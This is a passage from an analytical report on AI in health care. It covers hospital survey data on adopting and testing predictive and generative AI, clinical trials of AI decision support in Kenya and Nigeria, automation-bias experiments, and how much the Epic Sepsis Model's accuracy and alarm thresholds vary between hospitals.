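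All of these rates rely on the memory of the person who completed the survey. In 2024, 21% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for bias, and 15% didn't know whether it had evaluated them for accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that the share unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% to 17% in a year. It's hard to see how a hospital could test a model thoroughly without learning who made it, but the respondent may not have been involved in the testing.

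Less-resourced hospitals were adopting more predictive AI without a comparable improvement in testing it, a growing difference between hospitals that is also not visible in the averages. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share that checked most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% for system members but went from 44% to 41% for independent hospitals. The share stayed at 59% for critical access hospitals and rose from 63% to 74% for others. It rose from 69% to 80% for hospitals with the leading record vendor and went from 53% to 52% for those with other vendors.

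Multiplying Chang and colleagues' adoption rates by their accuracy-checking rates gives a rough estimate of how many hospitals resemble groups A, B and C in the earlier example.

| Hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive AI and check most models (like A) | Use it without checking most models (like B) | Don't use it (like C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System members | 65% | 21% | 14% |
| Independent | 15% | 22% | 63% |
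| Critical access | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Not critical access | 59% | 21% | 20% |

In every row, about a fifth of hospitals use AI without checking most of it. The rows differ in how many of the remaining hospitals check their tools and how many have none. Patients of independent hospitals are therefore no more likely than patients of system members to be in group B's position, but far more likely to be in group C's. Among hospitals that use predictive AI, however, 59% of independent hospitals haven't checked most of their models, compared with 24% of system members.

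The survey answers match the three groups only loosely. A hospital that answered "some" or "don't know" counts here as not checking. The association also didn't ask about *m*, the share of bad advice that doctors fail to catch.

The survey may also overstate how well hospitals in a larger system check their AI, because the question accepts data from the "hospital or health system". A rural hospital could answer yes based on tests at its parent system's city hospital, whose patients may be quite different.

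### Early adopters and careful adopters

The hospitals that adopted AI first may not be the ones that check it most. Everson and colleagues counted how many of the three checks each hospital applied to most of its predictive models, then looked at which hospitals were using generative AI.

| Checks on most predictive models | Share of hospitals with predictive AI | Using generative AI | Planning to within a year |
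|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% |
| Three | 47% | 40% | 40% |

Hospitals that did none of the three checks were the least likely to be using generative AI, which suggests that some skill with AI helps a hospital adopt more of it. About 80% of hospitals that did all three were using generative AI or expected to within a year, about the same share as hospitals that did one or two, but half of that 80% hadn't started. After adjustment, hospitals that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely than those that did one to be already using it rather than planning to, with a margin of error that puts the gap between about 5 and 20 points.

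Everson and colleagues interpret this as caution. They think the thorough hospitals could adopt generative AI but want more evidence first, like the people Rogers placed just behind the early adopters. That is plausible, but a few large hospital chains could also produce the pattern. In Chang and colleagues' data, for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to chains, had the highest rates of checking, with 83% checking most of their models for accuracy and the same share for bias. They were also unusually late to adopt generative AI, with 6.5% using it and 51% planning to within a year. If one head office decided for a hundred hospitals, that decision would appear in the data as a hundred cautious adopters.

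The regression accounts for ownership, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because the chains may differ from each other and the published method treats each hospital's answer as separate. The comparison group is also small, with only about 170 hospitals that did exactly one check.

Whichever explanation is right, using AI early was a poor sign that a hospital checked it well. Knowing only that a hospital used generative AI in 2024 wasn't enough to tell whether it belonged in group A or group B. The hospitals' answers also don't show whether they tested their generative tools, because the three checks concern predictive models. A hospital could monitor its sepsis alerts closely and not check its note-writing tool, or the reverse.

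Vendors may partly determine which hospitals adopt AI. Among hospitals that got predictive models from their record vendor, 48% were using generative AI, compared with 12% of those that used only models from elsewhere. When a vendor adds a tool to software that staff already use, the hospital may have to do little more than agree to switch it on, but testing the tool still takes people and time.

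### What has changed since 2024

AI has spread quickly since those answers. The 2025 round of the hospital survey had more than 2,500 respondents and a response rate of 50–60%, according to *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026), which presents the survey's findings on how hospitals exchange records. That round's AI questions are better than the earlier ones. In the *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (American Hospital Association, 2025), hospitals report whether they use generative AI inside or outside the record system, whether they use it for particular jobs such as drafting visit notes or discharge summaries, and what share of their generative tools they have evaluated.

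One of the new questions could mislead, however. The form's examples of accuracy for predictive models are sensitivity and specificity, which are standard measures of how often a model is right, but its example for generative AI is "usefulness of generated text". A hospital that had only asked doctors whether they liked the AI's notes could tick that box, even if nobody had compared the notes with what patients said.

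Commercial surveys are more recent but much harder to interpret. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93% of health systems deploy AI and that fewer than half of those have a dedicated data environment for testing it. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) gives 75%, up from 59% a year earlier, based on a market-research survey of executives at 120 health systems. OPEN MINDS's *50% Of Health Care Organizations Have Implemented Generative AI Tools* gives 50% at the end of 2025. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of US Census Bureau data, gives 27.6% for autumn 2026.

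| Source | Who counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pennic | Health systems | 93% |
| Fierce Healthcare | 120 health systems | 75% |
| OPEN MINDS | Care providers, insurers and technology firms (generative AI only) | 50% |
| Kent Applied | Businesses in health care and social assistance | 27.6% |

Much of the spread in these rates probably comes from surveys counting different units. A health system with forty hospitals counts as a user if any one of them has a tool, so rates for systems will be higher than rates for hospitals. The census figure covers a whole sector, in which small practices vastly outnumber hospital chains. That figure was 18.1% in November 2025, but the Census Bureau reworded its question between the two measurements, so some of the increase may not be real.

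Sources also differ on what the 75% figure measures. Fierce Healthcare describes it as the share of health systems now using AI, while Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, describes it as the share that "have implemented or plan to implement" it. In Everson and colleagues' data, including hospitals that plan to adopt AI within the next year would raise the share from 31.5% to 56%.

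The choice of respondents can also distort survey results. The Scottsdale Institute's *Study Reveals Rapid Adoption of Generative AI for Clinical Documentation* describes a survey of 43 health systems that run 856 hospitals, about 14% of the US total. According to the study of Epic's customers, all 43 reported using ambient tools, so the survey can't show who is being left behind. It also doesn't include the small independent hospitals that were furthest behind in 2024.

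### Doctors who use AI on their own

Surveys of doctors show higher rates of AI use than surveys of hospitals. Garewal reports that when the American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, 81% used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, with an average of 2.3 kinds of use each. By November, more than half of physicians surveyed by Doximity, an online network for doctors, said they used AI every day (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). They were also moving from paperwork towards clinical uses, such as searching the medical literature. Doctors who answer a technology company's survey may be keener on AI than most, so the Doximity figure could be too high.

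Physicians can report using AI even when their hospital reports that it doesn't. A doctor who types a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT on a phone is using AI for that patient, but Everson and colleagues counted only tools inside the record system. The 2025 hospital form added tools outside the record system, but a technology chief can report only the use they know about. Doximity's headline for its results was that few physicians have clear rules for AI.

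Neither physician survey separates tools that employers supplied from chatbots that doctors found themselves, so the extent of this hidden use is unclear. A hospital can't test a tool it doesn't know about, so unofficial use raises adoption (*a*) without local evaluation to lower *e*, leaving the doctor as the only safeguard. Group C could also be smaller than hospital surveys suggest, because some patients at hospitals with no AI of their own are presumably already getting AI-assisted care, in group B's conditions rather than group A's.

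### From a yes to a share of cases

In the four-quantity count, adoption (*a*) is the share of cases in which professionals use AI, but none of these surveys measures that share. Suppose half of all doctors use AI every day, the other half never do, and each doctor sees 20 patients a day. If the users consult AI about one patient a day, *a* is 2.5%. If they use it for every patient, *a* is 50%. Both are consistent with what doctors told Doximity, but they imply a twentyfold difference in error exposure. A hospital's answer that it uses AI is even vaguer, since it could mean a pilot in one clinic or a tool in every consulting room. Researchers could measure this share from software logs, at least for tools that the hospital supplies.

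Asking patients wouldn't help much in finding out who uses AI. *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which nearly half of US adults didn't know whether anyone had used AI in their care.

The questions about checking have a similar weakness, because the association asks whether hospitals evaluated their models but not what they found or what they did about it. A hospital that found its sepsis model missed most cases and kept it anyway would give the same answer as one that tested its model and replaced it. A technology chief answering a survey for a hospital, or a managing partner answering one for a law firm, probably also doesn't know how often staff accept bad advice from AI or how many errors they would have made without AI. Finding that out requires watching professionals work on the same cases with and without AI.

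## Trials of professionals working with and without AI

Two large studies at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested whether AI reduces errors in everyday care. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. A tool called AI Consult checks the officers' notes. Whenever an officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the record system sends the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice the officer can ignore, and a red box stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it.

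Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until she got a yellow alert from the tool to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says that without the alert she would have sent him home.

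An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when officers clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The later version runs in every visit, so adoption (*a*) is close to 1 for the officers who have it. The studies therefore mostly measure what officers do with the advice.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda gave half of its clinicians an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

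The tool averted a diagnostic error about once in 18 visits and a treatment error about once in 14. Those figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without AI and treatment errors in about 55%. The net benefit (*b* − *e* × *m*) was then large, at five to seven errors averted per 100 visits. However, most of the errors were probably mild. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

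Most of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. A bigger problem is that the physicians judged care from the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. If a clinician asked about a patient's cough but didn't write down the answer, the physicians could conclude that the clinician never asked. The tool could therefore improve the ratings just by getting the answer written down. The largest drop (32%) was in history-taking errors, and ratings of those depend heavily on what the clinician writes down.

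### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tracked patient outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which ones had been in the AI group. Two family physicians, who also didn't know the patients' groups, then judged each reported problem.

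Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduced failures, although the data are compatible with a modest reduction.

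AI looks slightly worse in the raw figures and better in the adjusted ones. This can happen when a larger share of the AI group's patients are at clinics where failures are common anyway. In the invented example below, AI lowers the failure rate by a quarter at each of two clinics.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
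| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 8 of 600 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics together | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

AI looks harmful in the last row only because most of its patients came from the first clinic. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Kenyan trial could be affected by it because it randomised officers rather than patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues don't give failure rates for each clinic, so the paradox is only the likely explanation. The adjusted figure is still the better guide, since it was the planned analysis and accounts for the imbalance.

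The estimated effect favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many at this trial's pace would take more than three years, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

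As in the first study, the notes improved. A panel of family physicians graded 2,000 visits and found that officers with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the decisions researchers could count changed little. Officers with AI prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% for officers without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5% without AI. Neither difference was statistically significant.

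Better decisions might also do little for most of these patients. Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better on their own. Other features of the trial may have hidden some benefit. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could swap advice, and some of those without AI had probably learned from earlier versions of the tool. Penda also audits its officers' work, so there may have been fewer errors to prevent than at an ordinary clinic.

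### Good advice that officers didn't take

AI can't prevent an error if the officer ignores its advice. The panel in Agweyu and colleagues' trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind. It rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

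That 71.6% mostly reflects officers not fully following sound advice, rather than blindly obeying bad advice. Of the 716 unjustified decisions, the officer followed the advice fully in at most 195, and the advice was neutral or unsafe in at most 82. That leaves at least 439 in which the officer received sound advice about a serious problem and didn't fully act on it, for no good reason that the panel could see.

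Korom and colleagues suggest that one cause is the timing of the alerts. When Penda tested alerts that appeared as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the alerts earlier, but clinicians still have little time. Njeri told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She said she finds the advice helpful about half the time, though it is seldom wrong.

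These officers had AI in every case, so the ignored alerts lower *b* in the four-quantity count rather than counting as forgone benefit.

### Two opinions of the same patients

The Penda studies do not show whether better notes mean better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, that was designed to distinguish better notes from better care. Each of 660 patients first saw one of 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and often stand in for doctors in rural areas. The health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model, and wrote a revised plan.

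The patient then saw a physician, who assessed the patient separately, provided the treatment, and then rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which one involved AI. Researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infections to patients with relevant symptoms. Comparing two plans by the same health worker for the same patient removes the differences between clinics and patients that complicated the Kenyan trial.

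After receiving AI feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said that AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Missing medication became slightly less common (down 2.5 points from 38%), but the health workers ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

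Three academic physicians then read the notes for 59 of the patients, with two of them rating each case. They judged that 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the plans made with AI contained an error. The physicians who had met these patients put the shares at 93% and 90%. The researchers had picked the 59 patients because the original plan was especially harmful or the two plans differed sharply in quality, so the figures don't describe typical patients. But both sets of physicians judged the same plans, so their disagreement suggests that a test based only on notes can make a tool look better than it is.

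Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. AI prompted health workers to do more for them, and the academics valued this more than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have better appreciated the long-term risks, but the on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work.

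The laboratory results, which don't depend on either group's opinion, were mixed. After feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 15 tests for urinary infection and 27 for anaemia, and each set found one case. About 11% of the patients researchers screened for anaemia had it, so testing 27 of those patients at random might have found at least as many cases.

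In the lost malaria case, the model's advice to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment was sound, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

### Picking out the helpful advice

Abaluck and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5, to sort the feedback's recommendations by whether each would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. The last column below shows the share of recommendations that health workers followed.

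| Effect on the health worker's plan | Recommendations per patient | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 1.98 | 37% |
| Further from the physician's plan | 1.32 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 19% |

If following the physician counts as being right, the Nigerian health workers rejected about two-thirds of the bad advice, much like the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. But the health workers also rejected almost two-thirds of the good advice, so they did little to distinguish good advice from bad and accepted about a third of each.

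A low *m* is therefore reassuring only if the professional accepts good advice much more often than bad, because ignoring the tool would reduce both *m* and *b* to zero.

The physicians' plans are an imperfect standard, since the physicians didn't test most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. Some advice that moved a plan away from theirs may have been correct. Poor notes by the health workers explain part of the bad advice. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the symptoms instead of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

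The health workers weren't treating anyone, and might have chosen more carefully with real responsibility. They would also normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that AI helps most where unaided care is weakest, because AI barely changed an error rate of 64%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

### When the prediction is wrong

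The Kenyan and Nigerian studies did not control the mix of good and bad advice. To isolate the effect of bad advice, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians worked through three cases alone and then six with an AI model's predictions. In three of those six, the predictions were wrong about at least one condition.

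Half of the clinicians saw all the predictions. For the others, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". The results below cover only the conditions that the model got wrong or for which it would have shown this message.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
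| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to treat patients who didn't need treatment and to miss patients who did. Withholding the predictions fixed the unnecessary treatment but not the missed cases. Before they started, the clinicians had to confirm that a withheld prediction meant nothing either way, but they still seemed to treat it as a sign that the condition was absent. Perhaps the conditions with visible predictions simply came to mind more easily. Software that failed to flag a dangerous drug also misled the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study, but nobody had told them that the warning was withheld on purpose.

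Hospitals might add this feature as a safety measure, and it would reduce the total number of errors. But these patients could still be worse off, because going without a needed treatment may be more dangerous for them than receiving an unneeded one.

A real tool would also do less well than the one in the experiment, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong and withheld all of them, along with a few correct ones. In a hospital, software can withhold only the predictions with low confidence scores, and some wrong predictions have high scores. Clinicians also always did the unaided cases first and may have tired by the end, which weakens the comparison with unaided work but doesn't affect the comparison between showing wrong predictions and withholding them.

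Doctors may be less easily swayed by AI when they treat real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares cases before specialist consultations. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that doctors weren't copying its text wholesale. But the researchers found no difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, so the chatbot may have had little influence on these decisions, good or bad.

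### Does AI help or mislead less experienced professionals more?

The spread of AI to understaffed hospitals would narrow the gap in care if less experienced professionals gain the most from it, but could widen the gap if they are the most easily misled. The evidence that they are misled more is fairly consistent.

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, wrong AI predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and by 10 among physicians, who train for longer. When the wrong predictions were withheld, the first group came back to within 5 points of its unaided accuracy, while physicians regained only 2 of the 10 points they had lost. The study was too small to test these differences properly, since only 66 participants were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

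Sánchez describes a stronger result from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A tool in routine use would probably be wrong less often, so radiologists might be even less prepared for its mistakes.

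*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI answers more often, and that people defer to AI more when its answer is hard to verify. The second finding may partly explain the first, because someone who has read fewer mammograms will find it harder to check an AI's reading of one.

Less experienced professionals could still gain more overall if AI corrected enough of their mistakes. Suppose a tool is wrong in a fifth of decisions and causes the losses that Jabbour and colleagues measured. To break even, physicians would need to gain 2.5 percentage points on the other four-fifths, and the assistants and nurse practitioners would need to gain 4.5. That may be achievable, especially for people with more errors to correct. But the Nigerian health workers, whose unaided plans were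 poor, gained almost nothing, and the Kenyan trial didn't compare the effect on stronger and weaker officers.

Experience with AI may matter in addition to experience in medicine. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians who had used decision support before lost 9 points when shown wrong predictions and regained all of them when the predictions were withheld. Those who hadn't used it lost 12 points and regained 3. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their familiarity with AI may not explain the difference. If it does, patients at late-adopting hospitals would face extra risk in the first months after a tool arrives, even if the tool has improved by then.

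### Stronger models and the cost of going without

Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, and much stronger models now exist. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests are worth the cost. The researchers tested it on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which introduced the system, describes how a doctor or AI works through each case by asking questions, ordering tests and deciding when to commit to a diagnosis, while another language model holds the case file and reveals only what they ask for.

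According to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* (Park, 2026), the AI system MAI-DxO got 83% of the cases right. General physicians got 36% right with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them. On a set of emergency department cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Such a large advantage raises the potential harm of not using AI. But the comparison is between AI alone and doctors alone, while *b* depends on what doctors do with AI's help, and the results can be very different. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, describes an earlier trial, from 2024, in which 50 physicians scored 76% on written cases with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so physicians who used it gained at most about an eighth of its advantage.

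If doctors captured an eighth of MAI-DxO's 33-point lead on emergency cases, AI would prevent a net of about four errors per 100 cases. If they captured half, it would prevent about 16. A hospital that used AI in only 10% of cases would make roughly 370 more errors per 10,000 cases in the first scenario, and 1,500 more in the second, than if it used AI in every case. The harm from going without AI therefore depends on how well doctors use it as well as on how good it is.

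More recent trials suggest that doctors may be able to do better than an eighth. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' work, and other research suggesting that training and closer collaboration with the AI bring larger gains. Its own simulation, in which the AI made suggestions during a live consultation, also found a sign of overreliance. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but if doctors respond by checking less, exposure to errors will fall more slowly than the models' error rate.

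The doctors in Microsoft's comparison were generalists, and Park cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The 47-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of what patients at a leading hospital would lose without AI. It may be a better estimate for patients at a small rural hospital with no specialists to call, although few of any hospital's cases are this difficult.

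As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, the simulation didn't measure what happened to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a large teaching hospital in Boston. Doctors there can call on specialists, so even a precise result may be a poor guide to how much the system would help a rural generalist.

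## One tool measured at several hospitals

The best evidence on how much one tool's error rate (*e*) varies between hospitals comes from the Epic Sepsis Model, a predictive tool that Epic supplies with its record system. It is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

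### How a sepsis alert works

Sepsis damages organs, and doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. Its early signs, such as a fever and a fast heartbeat, have many other causes.

Every 15 minutes the model uses the patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results and other data to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital chooses the threshold score at which an alert prompts staff to consider treatment.

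A low alarm threshold catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alarm, and specificity is the share of other patients who don't trigger one. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Researchers also use the AUROC, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing hospitals but doesn't measure how many cases a particular hospital misses.

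### The first version

Epic released the first version of the tool in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Outside researchers mostly found lower values. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65.

One likely reason is that the model treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Dutta and colleagues describe a study in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only the scores from before treatment.

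Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model's first version in two public emergency departments in Houston, where most patients were Hispanic or Black and had lower incomes. Within a six-hour window, its sensitivity was 14.7%, and 7.6% of its alarms were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

### The second version at four health systems

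Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four large US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
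|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | One academic hospital | One academic hospital | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
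| False alarms per correct alarm | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Median warning before doctors acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

Michigan would have more than twice as many false alarms per correct alarm as Oregon or Emory if it caught the same share of cases.

All four systems used the same definition of sepsis, which matters because the AUROC can change substantially with the definition. When Dutta and colleagues scored one set of predictions against three standard definitions, the AUROCs were 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That spread is almost as wide as the one between Wong and colleagues' four systems, so comparing AUROCs from separate studies is risky.

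The 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught, especially at Michigan. In a patient's first hour, the model can't produce a reliable score without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of them may have been so obviously ill that no doctor needed an alert. But Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in how quickly they can run the test, so a hospital with a slow laboratory may benefit less from the same software.

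Michigan had the lowest AUROC, but its correct alarms came a median of 7.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, compared with 1.4 hours at Emory (last row of the table). An early alarm is more useful to a patient than a late one, so *b*, the share of cases in which AI prevents an error, could be high where *e* is also high. The study didn't measure whether anyone got treatment sooner or survived because of an alert.

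### Copying another hospital's threshold

A hospital without the staff to test the model might copy a threshold from a respected hospital. Suppose Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37. Patients whose scores peaked between 14 and 36 would no longer trigger an alarm, and the model would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. Some doctors would take the lack of an alarm as reassurance, like the students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment. If Emory adopted Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more sepsis, but nurses and doctors would get many more false alarms and might start to ignore all alarms.

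Results for another Epic tool, which predicts death within a year, suggest how large the effect can be. Patel and colleagues report that a threshold of 45 identified 63% of deaths among people with advanced cancer at Stanford, but only 23% among older adults in the south-eastern US. These groups of patients are very different, so results at two ordinary hospitals would probably differ less.

The thresholds in Wong and colleagues' study also differ because each health system had tuned the model to its own past patients. A score of 30 at Emory and a score of 30 at Michigan therefore come from slightly different models. Tuning can improve accuracy, but it makes a threshold borrowed from another hospital even less reliable.

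### How often an alarm is correct

Even with identical sensitivity and specificity, two hospitals can have very different shares of correct alarms, because sepsis is more common in some places. The positive predictive value is

(sensitivity × incidence) / (sensitivity × incidence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence)).

At Michigan, 410 of every 10,000 patients had sepsis. With a sensitivity of 0.60, the model caught 246 of them and missed 164. It also raised false alarms for 17% of the other 9,590 patients, or about 1,630. So 246 of about 1,876 alarms, or 13%, were correct.

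The next table keeps Michigan's sensitivity and specificity and changes only the incidence, using rates that researchers found elsewhere.

| Incidence of sepsis | Where researchers found this rate | Share of alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | Two critical access hospitals in Massachusetts | 3% |
| 1.8% | MetroHealth | 6% |
| 4.1% | Michigan | 13% |
| 6.4% | Oregon | 19% |
| 18% | UCHealth, a regional health system | 44% |

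Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) found in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* that 44% of the first version's alarms at UCHealth were correct, a far higher share than the second version achieved at any of the four systems. The difference makes sense given the last row, because 18% of the hospital stays in the UCHealth study involved sepsis. The AUROC was only 0.73, and the score typically reached the threshold seven hours after staff first drew blood for a test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

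MetroHealth's alarms were correct 20% of the time because its specificity was 96%. At Michigan's specificity of 83%, only 6% would have been correct. A small hospital's alarms may be correct less often than MetroHealth's. Dutta and colleagues tested a tuned copy of the second version across Mass General Brigham, which includes the two critical access hospitals in the table. The AUROC was nearly the same at its academic, community and critical access hospitals (0.88, 0.90 and 0.89), but sepsis was about four times as common at the academic hospitals as at the critical access hospitals. If sensitivity and specificity were also the same everywhere, staff at the smallest hospitals would see by far the most false alarms for each real case, even though the model ranks their patients just as well.

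### Which hospitals get the more accurate tool

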